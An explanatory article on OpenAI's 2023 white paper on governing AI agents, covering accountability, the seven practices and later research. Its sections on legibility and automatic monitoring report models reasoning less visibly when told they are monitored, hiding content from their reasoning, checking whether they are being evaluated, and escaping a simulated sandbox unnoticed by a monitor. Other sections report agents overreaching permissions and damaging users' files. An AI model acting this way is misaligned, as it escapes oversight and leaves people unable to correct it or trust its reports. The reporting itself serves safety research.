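# "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems": OpenAI's 2023 white paper on responsibility for AI agents

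## The paper's question, its definitions and the parties it holds responsible

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* is a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023. The authors define an agent as an AI system that can pursue a complex goal with little direct supervision. For example, when a person asks for help baking a chocolate cake tonight, an agent works out the ingredients, finds a vendor and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. The authors ask who should be responsible for the damage when an agent gets something wrong. They propose that the people who build, run and use agents agree in advance on the precautions each should take, and they suggest seven, including testing an agent before use and making sure that someone can always switch it off.

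Sixteen people wrote the paper, with Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage as lead authors. The PDF lists Alex Beutel as an author and thanks Andrea Vallone in the acknowledgements, but OpenAI's web page for the paper lists Vallone as an author and omits Beutel.

Agents at the time were weak. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) introduced a test of 466 questions that are simple for people but require looking things up, such as how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled according to a US government website. People answered 92% of them correctly, typically in 6 to 17 minutes each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 15% with plugins and none of the hardest questions. In the talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, Shavit (2024) showed an agent that someone had told to optimise its own code. It started a second agent with the same instruction,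 which started a third, and no work got done.

Agents have changed a great deal since. On the public part of the same test, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored about 65%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates them by "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the GPT-4 of November 2023 at 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two years later, at 320 minutes. METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was at least 16 hours, The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added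 that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's white paper was therefore proposing rules for a technology that mostly did not exist yet, which is why many of its examples are hypothetical.

### Agenticness

Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. They divide it into four components and use it instead of drawing a line between agents and other AI systems.

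Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than a classifier that can only tell which of the two subjects a question belongs to. Environmental complexity is how many domains, parties and outside tools the work involves, and how long it runs. A program that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. A human customer-service representative can deal with a request that nobody has made before, but an automated system that follows fixed rules will probably fail. Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goal without a human stepping in. A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself under certain conditions, has more of it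 than an ordinary car.

An agentic system need not be conscious, have a body or have a will of its own; the authors generally assume that humans set its goals. Because agenticness comes in degrees, there is no threshold at which a system becomes an agent and precautions start to apply. The authors expect more agentic systems to need more precautions, but they give no scale for any of the four components, so the principle is hard to apply to a given product. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) revises the dimensions to autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and defines graded levels for each. Efficacy means how much an agent can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. It has no real counterpart in the original four components, though it bears most directly on how much harm an agent can do.

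### Developer, deployer and user

The paper assigns responsibilities to three parties. The model developer trains the AI model that powers the agent, and broadly determines what it can do and how it tends to behave. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around the model: its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the tools it uses to act, and the interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goals.

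"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" illustrates these roles with a scheduling assistant that an outside programmer builds on OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for making agents out of OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained GPT-4. It is also a system deployer because it runs the model and connects it to tools, such as a code execution environment. The programmer shares the deployer's role by designing the interface, choosing the system prompt and supplying an email template for the invitations. The customer who opens a session and says what to schedule is the user.

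Two parties can also share one role. If the programmer had trained GPT-4 further on their own data, they might share the developer's responsibilities. Shavit and colleagues' example therefore raises the question of how two firms in one role should divide its duties. They call this question important but leave it outside the paper's scope.

### The plane ticket to Japan

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

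The developer could have trained a model that follows its user's goals more reliably. The deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have refused to give purchasing authority to a system with a reputation for mistakes, and even the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. Each can therefore blame the others. In his talk, where the user wants a California roll and the ticket costs $2,000, Shavit called the result a diffusion of responsibility: when everybody could have prevented a loss, perhaps nobody feels that it was their job, and nobody has a reason to fix the cause. The paper also warns that the blame may fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

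"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" treats accountability as a source of incentives, meant to make harm rarer and less severe as efficiently as possible. This idea comes from the economic analysis of accident law. Someone must therefore stand to lose when an agent does damage, so the paper holds that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A "human entity" can be an individual, a company or another legal body. This rules out blaming only the AI system. Other scholars had suggested legal personhood for agents, coupled with compulsory insurance, or special regulation. Shavit and colleagues see these as attempts to solve the same problem, and argue that society needs an agreed baseline of practices that every prudent developer, deployer and user would be expected to follow.

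With a baseline in place, it takes much less time to establish who is responsible for the plane ticket. Suppose the baseline requires deployers to get the user's approval before any large purchase. If the assistant bought the ticket without asking, the deployer did not follow the baseline and should be held responsible for the loss. If the assistant showed the user the price and destination, and the user approved the purchase without reading them, the user may be responsible instead. This works only if all the parties knew their responsibilities beforehand, which is why Shavit emphasized general agreement in his talk more than the technical details of any one practice.

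The authors think this baseline, though not itself law, could help courts set a "standard of care", which is what a reasonable party must do to avoid liability. It could also inform regulation or private contracts, such as insurance against harm from agents.

However, the developer, deployer and user could all follow the baseline and the agent could still buy the ticket. None of them would then be at fault under the baseline, but the principle would still require someone to answer for the purchase. In legal terms, the choice is between negligence, where a party is liable only if it was careless, and strict liability, where it is liable regardless. The paper leaves that choice open and offers no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

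### The Air Canada ruling

Two months after the paper appeared, a Canadian tribunal decided a case in which a company had denied responsibility for its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with a different rule, which allowed no reduction after the trip. Moffatt booked, flew and then applied, but the airline refused the refund.

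Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Christopher Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had breached its duty to customers to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

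Shavit cited the case with approval in his April 2024 talk, as a sign that some human party has to be responsible when these systems go wrong. The case supports that principle, but it is much less useful for the plane ticket, because the chatbot only supplied information. Air Canada was also the only company before the tribunal, so Rivers never had to divide the blame between a developer and a deployer. He also didn't need a new baseline, because the existing law of negligent misrepresentation was enough. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), called the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed automated tools. Shavit expected the rules for agents to emerge partly through cases like this one, but he thought it a poor plan to leave the whole matter to judges.

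### What the authors leave out

Shavit and colleagues say in a footnote that their three-party scheme is not a prescriptive framework for allocating responsibility, which may vary with the context. For example, more of the responsibility for an agent that makes medical diagnoses may fall on the doctor who uses it if a hospital deploys it, but perhaps more should fall on the company if it markets the agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

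"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also leaves out the security of agents against attackers who try to hijack them, though it says this will probably be a significant challenge and need new practices. It therefore doesn't cover prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

The paper's other large omission is practices for training capable models that follow their users' goals. The paper says that methods were changing too fast and that nobody could yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from how it was trained, which was a fair reason in 2023. But in the plane-ticket story, the developer's remedy was to train the model better. Without training practices, much of the remaining work falls to deployers and users. A sceptical reader will notice that this is convenient for model developers, including OpenAI.

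"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" states that its seven practices, even together, are not enough to fully mitigate the risks of present-day AI systems, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

### Harms beyond any one party's duties

The accountability principle covers direct harms. The authors also list four indirect impacts, which arise from many agents operating at once and from society's reaction to them. They doubt that duties on individual parties can fully address these impacts.

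The first problem is the adoption race. Suppose coding agents write software quickly but occasionally leave a serious security flaw. A firm that believes its competitor uses them without human supervision may feel it has to do the same or lose customers. Soon every firm's code is open to attack, though each firm would have preferred to go slower.

Labour displacement is harder to predict. Agents widen the range of tasks routine enough to automate. This could make workers more productive or put many of them out of a job, and the gains may go mainly to people and firms already well placed to use the technology.

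Agents may also shift the balance between attack and defence. Cyber defenders still rely on human staff to monitor for intrusions, which is feasible partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. Defence would get worse if agents automated attacks and monitoring proved harder to automate, but it would improve if agents made monitoring cheaper than attacking. The paper does not predict which will happen.

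The last impact is correlated failure. Models trained on similar data with similar methods tend to fail in similar ways, so a single cause can disable many agents at once. The paper gives the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time and which keeps a few employees to take over those cases. If the company received 10,000 applications a day, the staff would normally handle 100. If every chatbot failed on the same day, they would face all 10,000, and loan approval would stop. An employee who foresaw this would struggle to justify hiring more staff, because the existing team is large enough on ordinary days.

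## The seven practices and the difficulties in each

Shavit and colleagues found their practices by imagining an agent going wrong and asking what someone could reasonably have done to prevent it. The practices are mostly familiar to anyone who has built AI systems. Shavit said in his talk that this was deliberate, because best practices should not surprise the people who have to follow them. Carrying them out is harder, and the paper lists open questions under each one.

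### Evaluating suitability for the task

Before anyone relies on an agent, the deployer or the user should test whether it does the job reliably in the conditions where it will be used. A deployer that had tested the shopping assistant on enough trial orders might have caught the error before a customer paid for a plane ticket to Japan.

An early customer of OpenAI tested an agent that troubleshoots problems on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. The customer divided the agent's work into information gathering, calculations and reasoning, and wrote tests for each. When there are too many subtasks to test, Shavit and colleagues suggest starting with the riskiest actions, such as financial transactions.

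An agent can pass all these tests and still be unreliable, because a long task gives it many chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task (the numbers are not from the paper). Its chance of completing *t* steps is then 0.99 to the power *t*, which is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the reliability per step. That gives about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in reliability per step can let an agent complete much longer tasks.

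Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial job of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and supplied both the plan and the numbers, so that only the execution could go wrong. Most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in the main experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Their earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in one go.

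On realistic tasks, researchers still disagree about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it stays constant. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 20 minutes. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. A deployer therefore can't safely infer the failure rate of a day-long job from tests on short ones.

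Shavit and colleagues see few better solutions than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Even then, the tests will miss rare events, as they have with self-driving cars. One successful run is also little evidence that an agent is reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, *GAIA* and a simulated customer-service desk. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. What counts as "sufficient" evaluation is still an open question.

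### Constraining the action space and requiring approval

Some decisions, such as making a large payment that nobody can reverse, are too important to leave to an agent if there is even a small chance of error. The deployer should make the agent stop and ask the user before it takes such an action. Other actions should be impossible for the agent, and the paper gives controlling weapons as an example. Deployers can also make an agent "time out" at intervals until a human has reviewed its work, so that it doesn't accidentally run unsupervised for long.

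Every limit on an agent makes it less useful. Shavit and colleagues also expect fixed restrictions to work less well as agents become more capable, especially if developers have not trained the models to follow them. They doubt that the sandboxes of 2023, closed environments meant to keep an agent away from outside systems, would contain a highly capable agent.

A user who must approve many of an agent's actions has little time for each and may start to agree to everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers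 refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so real users may be more careful. But that doesn't explain why the share of dangerous commands the testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

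Users were more careful in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but not careful enough to make approval safe. People who decided case by case approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the task required. In the first randomised sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case.

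Part of the problem is that approval requests can be uninformative. Shavit and colleagues ask how deployers can give users enough context to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. People may judge better when they can see what the agent is trying to do, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

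The practice has spread anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes major platforms as converging on agents that pause before consequential actions, while requiring approval for every action is already becoming hard to sustain. It also raises the question of how to tell whether human oversight is effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the user catches them, which is close to what Anthropic did with its testers.

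### Setting agents' default behaviours

Users never spell out everything they want. The model developer should therefore train the model to fill the gaps with common-sense defaults, and the deployer can add more through the system prompt. For example, an agent should assume that users would rather it didn't spend their money, and it should look for the least disruptive way to reach its goal. Either default might have stopped the agent from buying the plane ticket. Users should usually be able to override a default by specifically asking.

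When an agent is unsure what the user wants, and the answer would change what it does, it should ask. But each question interrupts the user, and answering some of them means sharing private information. A shopping assistant that asked about every item would save the user little work. Knowing more about the user doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since some AI systems tell people what they seem to want to hear.

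An agent has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong in order to ask at the right moments. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were better calibrated, so tasks they rated at 80% succeeded closer to 80% of the time. The ratings must also be higher for successes than for failures, or users can't rely on them to decide which results to check. Recent models were generally better at this on the customer-service test but not on *GAIA*, where some of the newest models did worse. The white paper focuses here mainly on whether agents know they have misunderstood a request, but the experiment measured only whether they knew they had failed.

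Agents need good defaults as well as permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that an agent can respect all its permissions and still do more than the task required. Shavit and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for a bad default when the developer never intended its model for the deployer's product.

### Legibility of agent activity

A user who can see what an agent is doing, and why, has a better chance of noticing a mistake in time. The deployer should therefore give the user a ledger of the agent's actions, and could also show the agent's reasoning and whatever the agent receives from tools or other agents. A ledger slows the agent down less than approval does, so it can cover many more actions. But the user may read it only after the agent has acted, which would have been too late to get a refund for the plane ticket. "Practices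 for Governing Agentic AI Systems" therefore recommends that actions users can only review later be easier to reverse than those that require approval.

A language model's reasoning is easy to display because the model writes out a chain of thought before it acts. Shavit and colleagues call this "a convenient source of truth" about how a system chose an action, but warn that it "cannot yet be fully relied on". Early research had found that models sometimes don't use the reasoning they write. The reasoning can also run to thousands of words per action, more than a user can follow, and a summary may leave out the part that matters. Later models might reason more efficiently in a form that people cannot read. An agent asked afterwards to justify an action is also likely to make up an explanation.

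The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has since measured some of this. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

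In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, the best of the earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A model that can work out more without writing it down needs to reveal less in its written reasoning. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

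Models may also behave differently when they are observed. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they were told they were being monitored. Google DeepMind reported a decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI reported one for GPT-6 Astra, although METR found no evidence that OpenAI's agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

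### Automatic monitoring

People can't read logs as fast as agents produce them, so the deployer or the user can have a second AI system review the agent's reasoning and actions. For example, a monitor could have caught the plane ticket in the order for cheesecake supplies just by checking whether each item was an ingredient. Shavit considered this practice in many ways the most promising of the seven.

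Automatic monitoring costs money. If the same model acts as both agent and monitor, the computing bill may double, and it rises further if the monitor writes out its reasoning. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss what a stronger agent does wrong. Deployers that compete on price therefore have a reason to spend less on monitoring. Anthropic's automatic check suggests the cost can be modest, since it adds a small amount of text for the model to process at each action, and Anthropic no longer charges its individual and team subscribers for it.

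Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because the deployer may have to keep sensitive records of what people do with their agents. Users may censor themselves if they don't know how others will use the records, and an authoritarian government could use the same system to control people.

Correlated failure can also affect an agent and its monitor. If they run on similar models, the same input may mislead both, and the harm may go unreported. An audience member at Shavit's talk proposed letting users have another company's model check the agent's answers. Shavit liked the idea, since more independent reviewers would catch more errors.

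Tests of monitors have had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's monitor on synthetic attacks, and the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor reviewed their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the test, 凤凰网科技 reported, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of its runs in the tests, which the 45% figure excludes. The monitor caught almost all the attempts that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

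Someone also has to act on the warnings. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. In one case, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours.

### Attributability

Testing, approval and monitoring work best when the people who run an agent want it to behave well. They are less effective against a criminal who uses an agent to defraud strangers, but the criminal might be deterred if victims could trace the agent back to its user. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its user. Identifiers would be optional in many circumstances, but third parties could require one in high-stakes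 dealings. For example, an airline could refuse to sell a $2,000 ticket to an agent without an identifier, while an agent that looks up recipes could remain anonymous.

In his talk, Shavit sketched how an airline might check an agent's identity. The agent signs a message with a private key, which is a secret code. The airline can verify the signature without seeing the key, and so knows that the agent is registered to a particular person or company. Websites already prove their identity in a similar way, with organisations called certificate authorities vouching for their keys. Shavit thought agents could use a modified version of this system.

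Criminals would have strong reasons to fake an identity, as they do with identity checks in finance. Shavit pointed out that those checks are hard to implement and often flag innocent people. Identifiers could also make it easier to watch how people use AI, so the authors want to allow anonymity in many circumstances. Identifiers also wouldn't help someone who never dealt with the agent, such as the victim of a hacker who used one to prepare an attack. The paper leaves the design of a working scheme to others.

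### Interruptibility and maintaining control

Switching an agent off is crude, but it may be the only remedy left once the agent is doing damage. The deployer should make sure that the user can always withdraw a single power, such as access to a bank card, or stop the agent altogether.

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause problems. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting of five people, and the user stops it after it has sent two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that nobody is organising. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents prepare a fallback in advance. In this case, the agent would first launch a small background program. If the agent is then stopped or crashes, the program notifies the two invitees that the agent has terminated and that the meeting may not take place.

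Complicated tasks need complicated fallbacks, some of which may require another agent. Shavit imagined a clean-up agent that reads the first agent's log to find out what to undo. He argued that agents should avoid actions that can't be undone, unless people accept that they can no longer really switch the agent off and demand far greater reliability from it. He also asked whether users should be responsible for approving an action only if it comes with a fallback.

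An agent should not be able to obstruct its own shutdown, and the white paper suggests making a graceful shutdown at the user's request the agent's primary goal. The shutdown must also stop any sub-agents the agent has started. Otherwise a user could stop the scheduling agent while a sub-agent went on sending invitations. Users have even less control over other people's agents, and can't take back a message that their own agent has already passed to one.

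If the user cannot or will not stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the compute provider could. The compute provider runs the chips that the agent uses, and Shavit called it the last line of defence. Shavit and colleagues think that both could bear some responsibility for significant harm that they could have halted. But to stop a harmful agent, a compute provider must know roughly what its customers are running, which threatens their privacy. It might also shut down harmless agents. Shavit and colleagues also consider automatic shutdowns when warning signs pass a threshold, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls too far.

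Stopping an agent sometimes does more harm than good. A malfunctioning agent may still be helping in a life-threatening emergency, or people may come to depend on an agent as they do on the electricity grid. The paper proposes deciding in advance how far developers, deployers and users will be responsible for an agent even after they lose control of it, so that they have a reason to keep control.

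### How the practices depend on one another

Shavit and colleagues intend the practices as "defense-in-depth", in which one layer catches what another misses. But when one layer is weak, the others have to catch more. They expect deployers to rely more on human approval for high-stakes actions as long as testing can't predict agents' behaviour well enough. An agent that works for hours may need hundreds of approvals, and people who face that many stop reading them. Checking then falls to an automatic monitor, which can only judge the actions and reasoning it can see and understand.

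Anthropic took this last step in August 2026, when it made its automatic check the default for most Claude Code subscribers. Four months later, AISI found that legibility, which monitors depend on, was declining, and it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

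## The grant programme and the proposals that followed

### The grants

OpenAI offered to pay other researchers to work on questions the white paper had left open. The call for applications, OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), ran from 14 December 2023 to 20 January 2024 and offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for projects lasting three to eight months. Anyone could apply, but OpenAI particularly wanted academic, non-profit and independent researchers, and it ruled out commercial products.

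The call listed questions under each of the seven practices, including when an agent should need human approval and how to make sure that the reasoning an agent displays is the reasoning it used. Another question was how well automatic monitors would withstand deliberate attacks, even though the white paper had set aside the security of agents against attackers. OpenAI also invited work on the indirect impacts, such as job losses and correlated failures.

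None of the listed questions was about how developers, deployers and users should share liability, although the case for a baseline depends on it. OpenAI preferred research that could influence agents within about 12 months, which may explain the omission. Applicants could still propose other questions about governance.

In his April 2024 talk, Shavit said that OpenAI had allocated the grants and was waiting for results. His colleague and co-author Rosie Campbell had led the programme.

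### Whose attitude to risk an agent should follow

One of the grants went to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask how much risk an agent should take on its user's behalf. They note in a footnote that the white paper does not explicitly address this question.

In their example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner. Both would enjoy a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting a table at 50%. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre restaurant. They agree on the values and the odds, so an AI assistant given only that information would choose wrongly for one of them.

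The standard theory of rational choice ranks actions by their expected utility. The expected utility of an action *A* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possible states of the world *S*:

EU(*A*) = Σ *p*(*Sᵢ*) × *u*(*A* | *Sᵢ*)

Suppose dinner at the new restaurant is worth 10, dinner at the mediocre one 4 and no dinner 0 (the numbers are not from the study). Trying the new restaurant then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 4, so by this theory Kate should take the chance too. The theory also ranks some very different gambles as equal. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001.

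Most people don't maximise expected utility, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s with two pairs of bets. In the first pair, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second pair, most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. No set of utilities fits both preferences, so an agent that maximised expected utility would sometimes make a choice that its user would reject.

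Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude, much as a personal assistant follows a client's wishes. An "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits. Human professions also differ in how closely they follow clients' wishes. Lawyers, for example, have to follow professional standards as well as their clients' instructions.

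A proxy seems right for choosing a restaurant, where only the user loses if the gamble fails, but it is harder to defend when other people bear the losses. An agent that copies a reckless user may endanger others and expose its developer to legal and reputational damage. If an agent gambles because its user likes gambling, the user seems more responsible for a bad outcome than if the developer had chosen that attitude for everyone.

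A developer building a proxy has to find out each user's attitude to risk. Economists often ask people to choose between hypothetical lotteries, because the answers are easy to turn into a precise model. But hypothetical choices don't predict actual choices well, and different versions of the method give inconsistent results. The study therefore treats people's reports of their own attitudes, and their track records, as more reliable.

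As a starting point, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose matching users to preset risk classes instead of learning a separate model for each person. Learning individual models would require data on many of each user's choices, and if those choices were unreliable, the agent would learn the wrong attitude to risk. Preset classes also have a weakness, since someone may be careful with their savings but willing to take risks when choosing a restaurant.

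The white paper's proposed defaults already imply a cautious attitude to risk, because the agent avoids spending money and looks for the least disruptive option. Such an agent would suit Kate better than Nate.

### Making agents visible to outsiders

Other researchers used the white paper as a starting point without receiving a grant to study it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, cite it for its account of agents and their risks, and thank Shavit for his comments. They argue that nobody can govern agents without knowing who uses them, where, how and why. They examine identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, which correspond closely to the white paper's attributability, automatic monitoring and legibility.

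Their main addition to identifiers is an attached record called an "agent card". It can name the agent's user, developer and deployer, list its tools and permissions, and give its safety test results. Suppose several people complain to a regulator that an agent is running a financial scam. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can find the matching card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

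A card could also have prevented the purchase of the plane ticket to Japan. It can state the user's goal, so an airline that read the card would have seen that the agent was shopping for cheesecake ingredients. But every other shop could also read the user's plans, so Chan and colleagues want the amount of information to depend on how risky the activity is.

They also separate monitoring from record-keeping, which the white paper often treats as one thing when it discusses privacy. A monitor can check each action as it happens and store nothing, just as a message filter can delete abuse without saving the conversation. Some cloud companies already offered business customers language models on these terms.

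However, a real-time monitor can catch only problems that are detectable immediately. If a company's hiring agent is slightly biased, the bias may become clear only after years of decisions, and investigators would need logs from the whole period. Other problems appear only when someone compares several agents. For example, competing firms' pricing agents could raise prices together even though each agent's behaviour looked normal.

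Deployers are well placed to do all this because they can see all the inputs and outputs of the agents they run. But people can download a model and run an agent themselves, and criminals have a good reason to do so. Chan and colleagues suggest compute providers could ask customers who run agents on a large scale to prove they have safeguards. Banks and online shops could refuse agents without identifiers.

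An agent can avoid this enforcement by skipping a shop's special interface for agents and clicking through the ordinary website like a human customer. If the most useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, those deployers also gain a great deal of power over users. One remedy is free certification, on the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that gives websites free security certificates. Chan and colleagues don't call for adopting any of these measures immediately, because they think researchers first need to understand the side effects.

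### Reputation, price and liability

An audience member asked what reason anyone would have to follow a baseline. Shavit replied that agents were an easier case than some other problems in AI governance. Users don't choose a model by how well its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities, so governments have to require such tests. But a user whose agent keeps making mistakes has a worse product and will tell other people. Shavit imagined a "Yelp for agents", a review site that would reward reliable agents and give deployers a reason to prove that they had adopted good practices.

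Earlier in the same talk, Shavit had raised the opposite worry: a race to the bottom in which deployers save money by monitoring less.

Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on what users can see. Customers would quickly notice if an agent bought plane tickets without asking, but they would be much less likely to notice weak monitoring. An agent that destroys a customer's files once in every 100,000 tasks could collect thousands of good reviews before the first bad one, while its lower price would attract customers every day. Reviews also do little to protect people who never chose the agent, such as the victims of a scam. Reputation is therefore a better incentive for making agents ask for approval than for monitoring or attributability.

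Liability law could give deployers a financial reason to monitor their agents, even if no customer ever noticed. Chan and colleagues suggest that compliance with visibility standards could affect how far people who deploy their own agents are liable. They compare this with American health-privacy rules, under which compliance with certain standards can reduce fines, and with a 2023 US government proposal to protect companies that follow good cybersecurity practices from private lawsuits. But greater legal protection for companies that follow the rules makes it more likely that victims will get no compensation. The white paper left this problem open when it declined to choose between negligence and strict liability.

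The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others, and Kolt (2025), who also worked on *Visibility into AI Agents*, applies them to AI in *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, whether it may delegate work to other agents or when it should report back. A human employee could raise the same problems, which employers usually deal with by rewarding good work, supervising it and enforcing the contract.

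Kolt argues that these methods may not work for AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and act very fast and on a huge scale. This is a strong objection to relying on human approval but a weaker one to automatic monitoring. A monitor can be as fast as the agent, although it may not understand the agent's decisions either. The objection also leaves much of the white paper's argument intact, because its incentives apply to the people and companies behind an agent, who can still lose money. Kolt concludes that governing agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to support visibility and liability.

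### Singapore's framework

Singapore has since published official guidance on many of the same topics. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the framework and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

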